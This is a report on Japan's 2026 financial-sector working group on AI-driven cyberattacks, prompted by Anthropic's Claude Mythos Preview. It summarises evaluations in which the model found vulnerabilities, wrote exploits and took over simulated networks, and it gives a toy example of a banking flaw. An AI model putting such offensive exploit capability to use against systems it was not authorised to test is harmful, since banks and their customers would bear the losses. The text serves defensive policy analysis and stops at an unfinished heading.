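# Japan's public-private working group on cyber threats to finance from Claude Mythos

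## What Claude Mythos can do and why it alarmed financial supervisors

In April 2026 Japan's financial authorities, its stock exchange group and its three largest banks agreed to form a working group on cyberattacks that use AI. They were responding to Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic that had proved very good at finding flaws in software. The group, which includes banks, software vendors, AI developers and public bodies, first met on 14 May 2026. It listed nine short-term measures, which the authorities then asked financial institutions to carry out.

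The agreement came at a meeting on 24 April hosted by the Financial Services Agency (FSA), Japan's financial supervisor. According to Yamazaki's report for Reuters, the other participants were the Bank of Japan, the country's central bank; the National Cybersecurity Office, the cabinet body that coordinates cyber defence across government; Japan Exchange Group, which owns the Tokyo Stock Exchange; and the three largest banks, known as the "megabanks": MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation and Mizuho Bank. Satsuki Katayama, who is both finance minister and minister for financial services, told reporters after the meeting that this was "a threat that is already upon us", in the FSA's translation, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026).

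Her case covered what such a model can do to software and what follows when a bank's software fails. The first part is much better documented.

### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in the way someone has configured it, that an attacker can use. For example, a bank's website might show each customer's statements at a web address ending in the account number, without checking that the person asking owns the account, because the programmers forgot to add that check. The missing check is a vulnerability because a customer who logs in and changes one digit of the address can read a stranger's statement. An exploit is the code or method that uses the flaw to break in or do damage, in this case a short script that tries every account number and saves the statements it receives. A patch is the software change that removes the vulnerability, here a few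 lines of code that add the check.

Security specialists call a vulnerability a "zero-day" when the software's makers do not yet know about it, and an "N-day" after they publish a patch. In one respect the patch increases the danger, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software and work backwards to the flaw. A bank remains exposed until it installs the patch, and a bank that moves money all day will want to test the change before applying it to the live system, which gives attackers more time.

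*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) calls the time between a fix's release and everyone installing it the "patch gap". Defenders used to have some weeks to install fixes because attackers were slow to reverse-engineer them. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft patched the flaw it used. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a 2023 vulnerability, took about two weeks to appear. Of 25 such flaws the security firm Mandiant analysed in 2020, 16 took attackers a month or more to exploit.

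Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, measured how much of that time Mythos Preview removes. They gave it 18 recent security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, and no internet access. It wrote working exploits for eight of them in roughly 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. If it had started when Mozilla, Firefox's developer, published that fix in its source code, the exploit would have been ready 18 days before the corrected browser reached users. The researchers then gave it 21 patches for the core of Windows, this time with only compiled programs and no source code. It produced eight complete exploits that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at a cost of $15,700 in usage fees, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft's automatic patching service, which is relatively fast, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's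 devices and forces a restart only on day 11.

These timings cover only part of an attack. The Firefox test ran against the JavaScript engine alone, outside the full browser, and a real attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and stay hidden. But writing the exploit was the step that depended most on scarce experts, so it was the step that gave defenders weeks to respond.

### Anthropic's announcement and Project Glasswing

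The June measurements came too late for the Tokyo meeting. In April, supervisors had Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), which said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security and used to run firewalls, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, for 16 years, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. In Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, the model chained several vulnerabilities to get from ordinary user access to complete control.

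*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple setup for the search. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and prompted the model, in one paragraph, to find a security vulnerability. The model reads the code, guesses where a flaw might lie, runs the program to test the guess, and writes up what it finds with steps to reproduce it. To divide the work, the researchers first had the model score every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain interesting bugs, then assigned separate copies of the model to different files, starting with the highest-scoring. Another copy checked whether each reported bug was real and worth attention.

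The OpenBSD flaw shows how subtle the finds could be. When one computer sends data to another over the internet, the receiver can report which stretches have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD's code checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start. A second bug could make the machine write to a memory location that no longer existed, but only if the start value was both below one limit and above another. This seemingly impossible condition can be met because the numbers wrap round after 32 bits. A start value about 2³¹ away from the real ones satisfies both comparisons, and the machine crashes. The thousand runs that found the flaw cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings.

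Mythos Preview's ability to exploit flaws, as well as find them, added to the worry. Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's previous best model, had turned a set of known Firefox vulnerabilities into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model one evening for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a complete exploit the next morning. The ability came with general improvement in coding and reasoning rather than from deliberate training, which suggests that any rival building a better programming model would produce similar abilities.

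All this was a developer's account of its own product, and outsiders could check little of it at the time. More than 99% of the vulnerabilities had no patch yet, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details and instead published cryptographic hashes, which let readers confirm later that the company held a given finding in April. Human contractors reviewed 198 of the reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them, which gives the ratings some support. Some of the vulnerabilities were also less useful to an attacker than they sound. The researchers thought the old FFmpeg flaw would be hard to turn into a working exploit, and the model failed to build one for a vulnerability it had found in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart.

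The backlog of unpatched flaws helps to explain why Anthropic did not make the model generally available. Anyone with access could have searched for the same flaws before they were fixed. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, as they did from earlier automated testing tools, but warn of a "transitional period" in which attackers could have the advantage if developers release such models carelessly. In a later post, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) say the model's skill at assembling complete attack chains concerned them most in internal testing.

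Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners for defensive work under Project Glasswing instead of releasing it generally. Most were large technology and security companies such as Microsoft, Google and Cisco, and JPMorganChase was the only bank. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. None of the 11 was Japanese, and the American government later helped Japan get access. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by the start of June, when the company added about 150 organisations. In October Anthropic moved Glasswing's members into the "Specialized Access" tier of a broader programme for security professionals.

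### The British institute's tests

The best outside evidence in April came from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests the most capable AI models. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, a model must find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

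Such tasks test skills one at a time, whereas a real intrusion combines dozens of steps across many machines. AISI therefore built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems. AISI capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and performance was still rising at the cap.

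The simulated networks were easy targets, with no security staff fighting back and little of the defensive software that real companies run. The model also started with access to the network and was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself once inside, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. Megabanks are presumably well defended, so this limit matters a good deal for the Japanese argument, though people tend to leave it out when they cite the result.

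In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported higher scores for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. According to the research group Epoch AI, the model had an early version and a much stronger one from April, and Glasswing's members received the stronger one. AISI's first scores therefore probably understate the capability of the model those members received. GPT-5.5, from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, soon completed The Last Ones too, in 3 of 10 attempts.

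The same post tracks the length of tasks that the best models can complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take humans. AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both exceeded the faster trend, but the estimates for these two models are imprecise because they succeeded at nearly all of AISI's longest tasks.

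On 1 December 2026, the institute published a result that removes part of the April caveat. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with stronger security controls and, unlike The Last Ones, no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 of its completed runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in all 11. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median solution took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

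The more important gap remains, since Zero Energy had automated defences but still no security team watching and responding. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists further limits. The network was smaller than most corporate ones, AISI had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. Even so, by late 2026 the best models reliably beat a much harder network than the one Mythos Preview had solved three times in ten. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), addressed to all kinds of organisations.

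### Why supervisors treat finance as different

Katayama's remarks on 24 April help explain why finance ministers and central bankers so quickly took up a danger that faces organisations of every kind. She said financial institutions are closely connected, work in real time and depend on the public's belief that the money is there, so an attack on one could spread quickly into the markets and damage confidence in the rest. Attacks on logistics companies and manufacturers, by contrast, had seriously disrupted shipping and customer management but had not shaken confidence in the financial system. She added that very few people in Japan lack a financial account and that these accounts also connect to public systems, so the harm could reach well beyond ordinary banking.

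*金融システムに対する AI の脅威* ("The threat of AI to the financial system"; Kashiwamura [柏村], 2026), a paper for the Dai-ichi Life group's research institute, describes how disruption would spread through the securities market. If an attack disabled a stock exchange, or the central depository that records who owns which securities, trades would stop going through and completed trades would stop settling, so buyers would not get their securities and sellers would not get their cash. Brokers and trust banks counting on those securities or that cash would pass the problem on to their own customers. An outage at a manufacturer can ruin the company and hurt its suppliers, but it rarely leaves thousands of unrelated firms unsure what they own.

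Kashiwamura supports this with two sets of figures. An International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper of March 2026 found that cyber incidents in finance had risen over ten years, and that securities and commodities markets and their intermediaries accounted for about 33% of them. In a Bank of England survey from the first half of 2026, 82% of respondents named cyberattack as a main risk to the British financial system, and 32% named AI, up 11 percentage points from the previous round. Both are weak evidence about Mythos, because the IMF paper counts incidents from before the model existed and the survey records what people in the market fear.

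Katayama also cited recent discussions at the IMF, the G7 and the G20. She disclosed little of what ministers had said there, beyond a general recognition that "this time the scale is different". The Bank of Japan's governor, Kazuo Ueda, told the meeting that central bank governors had discussed the matter too. Katayama expected it to come up again at the G7 in Paris in mid-May and at the G20, where the United States held the presidency and wanted to address it. The concern was widespread among governments, but these discussions add no independent measure of the risk, and officials in every capital were relying on much the same few documents.

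One finance minister had privately asked Katayama whether governments could limit the spread of such models. She doubted it, saying that access to Mythos was limited for now but later systems might be open to everyone, as Linux is. The evidence tends to support her. In tests during 2025, AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed models in cyber skills by 6 to 10 months, and the gap has since narrowed. The institute cautions that this does not predict whether open models will match Mythos Preview's more recent jump in ability.

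Asked what threat Mythos posed, Katayama said she assumed that systems would be disrupted for a long time. She said this was not hard to imagine, but it was still unclear "exactly where or how that disruption would materialize". Yamazaki noted the same day that no breaches related to the model had been reported.

The argument from interconnection would hold for any long outage at a big bank or an exchange, whether the cause was an AI model, a human gang or a botched software update. It helps show how large the loss could be, but not how likely an attack is to succeed. Concluding from AISI's April result that an attack could shut down a megabank requires assuming that a model able to take over a small, undefended network could also get through a large, guarded one, which nobody had shown in April.

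The April evidence supported a narrower worry about speed. Yamazaki pointed out that banks rely on complex and often decades-old technology. The megabanks said they face enormous numbers of attacks every day and deal with each as it comes, partly by applying patches. That works while attackers need weeks to turn a flaw into an exploit. Katayama's two practical requests fit this worry better than they fit her talk of spreading panic. She wanted institutions to patch vulnerabilities faster after learning of them and to prepare better for the incidents that get through. A bank can do both without knowing where the attack will land. Working out exactly what it faces is harder, and the megabanks told her there were limits to how far any one bank could do that alone.

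## How the group was formed, who belongs to it and what powers it has

### From the April meeting to the first session

Fourteen people attended the coordination meeting on 24 April, according to the FSA's magazine, *Access FSA*. Katayama brought the FSA's commissioner and another senior official. Ueda came with Kamiyama, an executive director of the Bank of Japan, and the National Cybersecurity Office sent one person. The megabanks and Japan Exchange Group each sent their top executive and a second executive, usually the one in charge of cybersecurity. Kato, the president of Mizuho Bank, was also chairman of the Japanese Bankers Association. No software company, AI developer or regional bank took part.

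Katayama proposed a working group in which specialists would take the discussion further, and everyone agreed. She told reporters that one might call it "a Japanese version of Project Glasswing for the financial sector", in the FSA's translation. In both, competitors and their suppliers work together on defence. The comparison is generous, though, because Glasswing also gives its members Mythos to search their own code. The Japanese group gave its members a forum for discussion, and access to the model came through separate dealings with the Americans.

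The group would discuss AI and cyberattacks in general as well as Mythos, but nobody had decided by that day whether it would consider restrictions on AI. She set no target date, because another model might appear within weeks. She expected online financial services to join, along with the IT companies that distribute and install patches. The FSA would run the group for the time being because it supervises the sector.

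Katayama spoke of the group as already established, while Jiji Press' *Japan to Set up Panel to Address Risks from Claude Mythos* (2026) more accurately called it a plan. The group did not meet for another 20 days, a period that included Japan's Golden Week holidays. On 12 May, the day she met the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, in Tokyo, Katayama announced that the group would start work that week. Okasaka (2026) reported in *Japan's bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats* that 36 entities would attend. The agenda covered what to do when someone finds a vulnerability, how to defend against attacks, and how to plan for attacks that the defences fail to contain. The FSA was also considering sharing information with American and other foreign authorities. The group first met on Thursday 14 May.

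### Who belongs to it

The FSA published the membership the same day in *Working Group under the “Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures”* (2026).

| Type | Members | Number of bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Financial institutions | MUFG Bank, Sumitomo Mitsui Banking Corporation, Mizuho Bank, Japan Exchange Group, Seven Bank, Rakuten Bank | 6 |
| IT vendors and AI developers | Anthropic Japan, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft Japan, Amazon Web Services Japan, IBM Japan, NTT DATA Japan, NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu, Nomura Research Institute, BIPROGY | 12 |
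| Industry associations | Japanese Bankers Association; Regional Banks Association of Japan; Second Association of Regional Banks; National Association of Shinkin Banks, with the Shinkin Banks Information System Center; Shinkumi Banks Association, with the Shinkumi Federation Bank; National Association of Labour Banks, with the Rokinren Bank; Life Insurance Association; General Insurance Association; Japan Securities Dealers Association; Financials ISAC Japan; Center for Financial Industry Information Systems | 14 |
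| Public bodies | FSA (secretariat), Bank of Japan, Ministry of Finance, National Cybersecurity Office, Japan AI Safety Institute | 5 |

The table adds up to 37 bodies, one more than Okasaka's 36. The FSA's list has 34 lines, but three of them pair an association with its central bank or computer centre, so counting each body separately gives 37. Leaving out the FSA, which is the secretariat, gives 36. This is the most likely explanation for the figure, which the FSA did not explain in its notice.

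The FSA also has not published what it wanted from each member, but their businesses make it fairly clear. The banks and the exchange know which of their systems matter most and how an outage would affect customers. Rakuten Bank operates online and Seven Bank mainly through cash machines, so their customers have few other ways to bank when those systems fail.

The group includes the vendors because many Japanese institutions pay outside companies to maintain and run their systems, as the FSA noted in its *Request Regarding “Short-Term Measures for Financial Institutions”* (2026). A plan to patch faster will achieve little if the vendors' engineers cannot keep up. Microsoft and Google, both Glasswing partners, also write a lot of the software that will need patching.

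Most of the associations represent institutions with no seat of their own: regional banks, insurers, brokers, and the cooperative lenders known as shinkin banks, credit cooperatives and labour banks. In its notes for labour banks, dated 28 May, the FSA promised to share the group's results with non-members "in an appropriate form" (金融庁, 2026, translated). Two of the associations have technical roles. Financial firms share warnings about attacks through Financials ISAC Japan, and the Center for Financial Industry Information Systems publishes security guidelines for their computer systems.

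Among the public bodies, the Bank of Japan runs the system banks use to settle payments with each other, and the National Cybersecurity Office links the group to the rest of the government's cyber defence. The Japan AI Safety Institute provides expertise on AI models and does not sell any itself.

The chair is Osamu Terai, whom Okasaka, citing the FSA, identified as chief information security officer of Mizuho Financial Group, Mizuho Bank's parent company. *Access FSA* lists him at the April meeting as a managing executive officer of Mizuho Bank. The two descriptions are compatible, since one is a job in the group and the other a rank in the bank, and Katayama said the megabanks' presidents had brought their chief cybersecurity officers. A Mizuho executive may have been chosen because of Kato's position at the Japanese Bankers Association. The FSA's notice of 14 May does not name a chair,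 so the identification of Terai as chair rests on Okasaka's report alone.

### What a request from the FSA means

The group cannot give banks orders. The FSA said the group's purpose was to build a common understanding of the threat and consider responses together. The group's nine measures reached financial institutions on 22 May, attached to a letter from the authorities. Four senior FSA officials and Kamiyama of the Bank of Japan signed the Japanese original, but Terai did not. The English version has no signatures, so a foreign reader could easily miss that the Bank of Japan was a joint sender.

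Political direction comes from above the working group. According to the FSA's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), Katayama had briefed the prime minister the day before, and the prime minister wanted her to lead the response with Matsumoto, the minister for digital policy.

The officials cited no statute in the letter, threatened no penalty and did not tell institutions to report back. They asked for the direct involvement of top executives and, in a footnote, suggested a timeframe of about a month. The request appears to be what Japanese law calls administrative guidance. Recipients may decline such guidance, and officials may not punish them for doing so. But the Banking Act also lets the FSA demand reports, inspect banks and order them to improve their operations. A bank that ignored the request and then suffered a serious breach would have to explain itself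 to the FSA.

The FSA's notes for labour banks show how the agency has followed up on earlier requests. In July 2025, after intruders had broken into customers' securities accounts, it asked for stronger login checks that resist fake websites. By February 2026 it had written similar expectations into its supervisory guidelines and said it would monitor institutions against them.

The other request, from September 2025, concerned criminals' use of bank accounts. The FSA surveyed institutions that November and December and compared their answers with those from a January survey. The institutions had got better at warning customers that selling an account is illegal, and at analysing how criminals misuse accounts. They had made limited progress on anything that needed changes to computer systems, such as detecting suspicious online transactions and holding them in time. This is not encouraging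 for the May request, because most of its nine measures concern computer systems and the suggested period of one month is much shorter than the gap between those surveys.

The FSA repeated the May request to credit cooperatives on 4 June (金融庁, 2026) and to the major banks on 16 June (金融庁, 2026). In *金融機関は AI 攻撃を AI で防げるのか* ("Can financial institutions stop AI attacks with AI?", 2026), Kashiwamura took the request as a sign that AI-driven attacks had become a present concern for supervisors and management. That seems right regardless of the request's legal force.

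### How often it has met, and what outsiders cannot check

The group has met at least once and probably twice. Jiji Press' *Japan Eyes Financial System Shutdown in Mythos Attack* (2026) reported a meeting on 20 May that considered a draft measure on deliberately shutting down systems. The FSA mentioned only a 14 May meeting in its letter of 22 May and its notes of 28 May and 4 June, so Jiji may have been describing a smaller drafting session. But in the Japanese version of the letter, the FSA called the 14 May meeting "the first", a word missing from the English version, and a meeting on 20 May to review the draft would fit the letter's date.

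There is no public sign of a later meeting, or of any change in membership, up to early December. The FSA's June reminder to the major banks is about the request and does not mention the group. *現下の情勢を踏まえた金融機関利用者へのお願い* (2026), the FSA's 6 November notice asking bank customers to take precautions after a run of data leaks, does not mention the group either. It cites the emergency package that ministers adopted that day. Katayama had said in April that meetings would follow events rather than a schedule, so a long gap would not mean the group had lapsed. It could also have met several times without announcing the meetings.

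The FSA does not publish details of the proceedings because, it says, they involve cybersecurity information. This makes sense for much of what members might discuss, such as a bank's weakest systems or how few engineers a vendor has on call at night, because attackers could read published minutes. It is a weaker reason to withhold meeting dates or a general agenda, and the FSA had already given Reuters an outline of the agenda before the first session.

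As a result, outsiders cannot tell who proposed which measure, whether anyone objected, or how much of the text the secretariat had written beforehand. The letter came only eight days after the first meeting, and there were 36 organisations to consult, so the FSA probably brought a draft to the meeting or wrote one very soon afterwards.

### Anthropic and OpenAI as members

In May, Anthropic held the details of the unpatched vulnerabilities and decided, subject to whatever the American government wanted, who would get the model next. The banks and the FSA could not find out either for themselves, but banks needed some idea of both to know how long they had. The footnote in the May request that suggests a month also tells institutions to take account of what AI developers are doing. OpenAI's presence helped too, because its GPT-5.5 had similar skills, and a group that heard only from Anthropic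 might have prepared for Anthropic's model alone.

Both companies also sell AI to businesses, and banks worried about cyberattacks are promising customers. While the group was drawing up its measures, Anthropic was advising the megabanks, which were trying to get access to Mythos. By August, *Banks in Japan Turn to AI for Cyberdefense* (Amari, 2026) was describing partnerships between Japanese banks and AI companies including Google and Anthropic.

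The IT vendors have a similar interest, because they can charge for extra patching. BroadBand Security, a Japanese security firm outside the group, began selling a package of help with the May request on 5 June, two weeks after the letter, according to クラウド Watch's *BBSec、「フロンティアAIによる脅威」を踏まえた…* (2026).

The measures show little sign that the AI developers steered them. The letter repeats AISI's caveat about well-defended systems, which does little to promote the developers' products. None of the nine measures requires a bank to buy an AI tool, although the text recommends automating the handling of vulnerabilities in the longer term.

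The letter's omissions are more concerning. All nine measures apply to financial institutions, and none commits an AI developer to anything, such as warning banks before it releases a stronger model. This may be because the FSA supervises banks and not AI companies. But the banks want more from the developers. The Japanese Bankers Association, a member of the group, submitted comments to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. It asked for more openness about model changes and incidents, and warned that keeping access to AI services was itself a growing risk. It is not public whether the banks raised any of this in the working group, where Anthropic and OpenAI were present.

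### The Australian alternative

Australia's supervisors involved far more firms and published more of what they heard. Broker Daily's *APRA and ASIC roundtables urge action on frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks and insurers, and the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), which regulates companies and markets, first issued open letters on the risks and the response they expected. They then held nine roundtables for more than 600 people from 380 entities, ranging from banks to mortgage brokers.

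Japan formed a small group first and sent a letter to everyone afterwards, the reverse of Australia's order. The group produced a specific list of tasks very quickly and included vendors and AI developers alongside the banks, whereas Broker Daily mentions only financial firms at the Australian roundtables. The Australian format let small firms speak for themselves instead of through an association, and some larger firms used the sessions to share knowledge and resources with them.

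APRA and ASIC also published the main themes. Participants wanted reliable patching, tested recovery plans and clear rules about who decides what in a crisis, and they worried that trouble at a shared supplier could spread. The Japanese measures include much of this. A summary at that level of detail seems unlikely to help an attacker, so the FSA could probably publish one too.

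## The American role and Japan's access to the model

### Bessent's promise and the June announcement

Japan got access to Mythos Preview through talks between the Japanese and American finance ministers during the working group's first weeks. Bessent stopped in Tokyo on his way to China. He had dinner with Katayama on 11 May and met her for about 35 minutes the next morning, according to the Ministry of Finance's *Japan-U.S. Finance Ministerial Meeting (May 12, 2026)* (2026). The ministry listed AI-driven cyber threats, the Middle East, exchange rates and critical minerals among the subjects, but did not mention access to any model.

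Nor did Katayama when she spoke to reporters two minutes after the meeting ended. Ten days later she said, in the FSA's translation, that Bessent had told her directly that the Japanese government and financial sector would get access within about two weeks, and that he had then repeated the intention to the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, promising to move as fast as possible. Adnkronos' *PM Takaichi, U.S. Treasury Chief Meet before Trump’s China Trip* (2026) reports that Takaichi told him she was worried about the malicious use of models like Mythos. The public remarks by Bessent that Reuters quoted that day, in a report carried by the Miami Herald, were about currencies and the economic partnership. The evidence for the promise therefore comes from Japanese accounts, though later events support them.

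Officials from the three megabanks also met Bessent on 12 May. Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* says the American side signalled it would "positively consider" giving them access, which the Japanese government had also requested. The next day, Reuters reported that the banks would get access. *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks*, by Yamaguchi, Uranaka and Nussey, cited one person with direct knowledge of the matter. Bridge's *Japan's megabanks set to access Anthropic's Mythos as soon as this month* cited the business daily Nikkei, which said Bessent had probably told the banks the news himself.

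The two weeks ran out on 26 May. Three days later Katayama told reporters, in the FSA's translation, that when the Americans say two weeks "it sometimes turns into four weeks". She guessed that the Americans were still deciding how to handle an executive order and what relationship Mythos had with the Department of War. She had just asked OpenAI's chief strategy officer about that relationship and had not got a clear answer. He did tell her that OpenAI, in coordination with the American government, was giving certain Japanese financial institutions access to GPT-5.5-Cyber. Katayama said this was the first access to frontier AI that Japan had obtained.

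At 10:45 pm on 2 June she announced that the Japanese government and "some Japanese financial institutions" had joined Project Glasswing. According to the FSA's transcript, she said that Japan could now use Mythos Preview but that she did not know when work would start. Because the contracts were between private companies, she refused to confirm that the institutions were the megabanks, but she pointed to "the scale of transactions" and to the way leadership of the banking industry rotates among banks. Both hints fit the megabanks, as do the May reports. Anthropic did not name the new members either, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

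Katayama credited Bessent with keeping his word. It is hard to tell how much difference Bessent made, because Japan joined as part of Glasswing's general expansion in June, which added organisations from more than 15 countries. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that the European Union's cybersecurity agency was due to join at about the same time. Anthropic said it had worked with the American government on the expansion for several weeks, but did not mention Japan or the Treasury. Some Japanese organisations might well have joined anyway, though the talks may have given the banks and the government priority.

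### What "US government input" means

Okasaka reported on 12 May that the working group would use input from the American government to develop its view of the threat. Katayama gave the fullest public account of this input that morning. According to the FSA's translation of her remarks, the American government had built up some understanding and cooperation with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the two countries were "moving in the direction of" sharing that information. She had also heard that the Treasury and the companies had made considerable progress on "protocols" in the previous two weeks, but she did not explain the term.

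American officials then gave G7 finance ministers and central bank governors what she called a very detailed explanation in Paris on 18 May. The FSA's record gives few details of it because the discussion was confidential, but she said no country had taken a particularly negative view of access.

No American government body is on the group's membership list. The FSA has not said whether American officials attended a meeting, whether they sent the group any documents, or whether the information-sharing it was considering in May ever became a regular arrangement. On 12 June the American government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models, and four days later Katayama said that Japan had still not received "a precise and official explanation", which suggests that any information-sharing was limited.

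### Why finance ministers were involved

A bank's contract with Anthropic is a private matter, and Katayama said that the Japanese government had paid nothing and was staying out of the terms. But in May Anthropic was not free to sign up any foreign bank it chose. The Next Web's *Mythos goes to Tokyo* cites reports that the White House was blocking Anthropic from adding more partners. Katayama supposed that the Americans had to settle questions about classified information, defence and access for the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Japanese banks could hardly negotiate those matters themselves.

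The Treasury was a natural channel because it had taken up the problem early. In April, it and the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, called in the chief executives of the country's largest banks to warn them about Mythos. Katayama, who held both finance posts, was the Treasury's obvious counterpart, and by 12 May she had met Bessent in person five times.

She also argued on 2 June that finance had a special claim, because banks cannot work without cross-border transactions and a particularly large volume of instantaneous ones runs between Japan and the United States. An attack that stopped a Tokyo bank from paying might leave an American bank waiting for the money, so Bessent had his own reasons to help. Finance is also a licensed industry everywhere, so governments already deal with each other about its safety.

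This route naturally favoured banks. Katayama said she had also named other critical sectors in the talks, and left it to Matsumoto, the digital minister, to explain what they would get.

### How a bank uses the model for defence

A bank first chooses what to examine, such as the program that handles transfers between its customers. It might then make a copy with invented accounts, separate from the live system, and give the model the source code and permission to run the copy.

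The model reads the code and finds no check that the amount is above zero. It tests this on the copy by entering a transfer of minus ¥10,000 from one account to another. The sender's balance goes up by ¥10,000 and the recipient's goes down, so a customer could use the flaw to take money from strangers. The model reports the flaw with the steps to reproduce it.

An engineer then repeats the steps and checks whether the attack would work on the live system. The attack might fail there because an older system behind the transfer program rejects negative amounts. In that case the bank should still correct the program, but can fix more urgent flaws first. Confirming reports takes skilled people. Anthropic says the bottleneck in security has moved from finding vulnerabilities to verifying, disclosing and patching them, and that Glasswing's members have used outside firms to help sort the model's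 findings.

The model can also draft the patch, which in this case might be one line that rejects any amount of zero or less. Programmers must check that the new line does not break something else, such as refunds that the bank records as negative transfers. After testing, the bank installs the patch on the live system.

If a vendor wrote the program, the bank reports the flaw privately to the vendor, which can fix it for every customer. Announcing the flaw before it is fixed would show thieves how to rob the other banks that use the program. The Next Web says that Glasswing's terms restrict what members may disclose, and describes Mozilla's use of the model as a template. Mozilla's engineers received the findings in confidence and released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 vulnerabilities.

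Banks can also use the model to check new programs before release, carry out simulated attacks, or rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors. Anthropic lists all of these among the defensive uses of its models.

In Japan, much of this work falls to vendors. Katayama said that only companies such as Microsoft or Apple could do all the testing themselves, and that ordinary companies would need outside specialists. She said vendors were taking part in preparations "under Japan's version of Glasswing", her name for the working group. Her remark is the clearest sign that the group is linked to the use of the model. She would not say whether the vendors had themselves joined Glasswing.

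She explained on 29 May that vendors could also apply the lessons elsewhere. A company that fixes a flaw for a megabank knows to look for it at its other customers. But this works only where systems have something in common, and she would not promise that it would help other industries.

### What the model cannot fix for a bank

A bank can take all these steps for software if it has the source code and employs people who understand it, but much of the software it runs does not meet those conditions. The FSA warned in the May request that the risks may extend to other companies' software and services, including open-source components, which are freely published code that programmers build into their own products.

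The bank can at least search open-source code for flaws, since anyone can read it. To fix a flaw, it must either get the volunteers or companies who maintain the component to accept its change, or keep its own altered version up to date indefinitely.

Banks usually receive commercial software as a compiled program without its source code. Mythos Preview can find flaws in such programs, as it did with Windows, but many licences forbid customers to reverse-engineer the software, and only the vendor can properly repair it. An online service run by another company is harder to check because the bank has no copy to examine, and attacking the live service without the owner's permission could be a crime. For both kinds of product, the bank depends on the supplier to search its own code for flaws.

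Some suppliers have access to Mythos Preview. Hitachi (2026), a member of the working group, announced on 8 June that it had joined Glasswing and would use the model on software that it builds and maintains. Its announcement mentions energy and other social infrastructure but not banking, so it is unclear whether the banks that use Hitachi's systems will benefit.

Using an American company's model may also require a bank to send its source code abroad, which Katayama called a major concern in the financial sector. A store of banks' code and lists of unfixed flaws would be a valuable target for thieves. On 24 June, according to the FSA's translation, she praised Google for having data centres in Japan and terms that rule out storing customers' data or training on it.

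### Who has access

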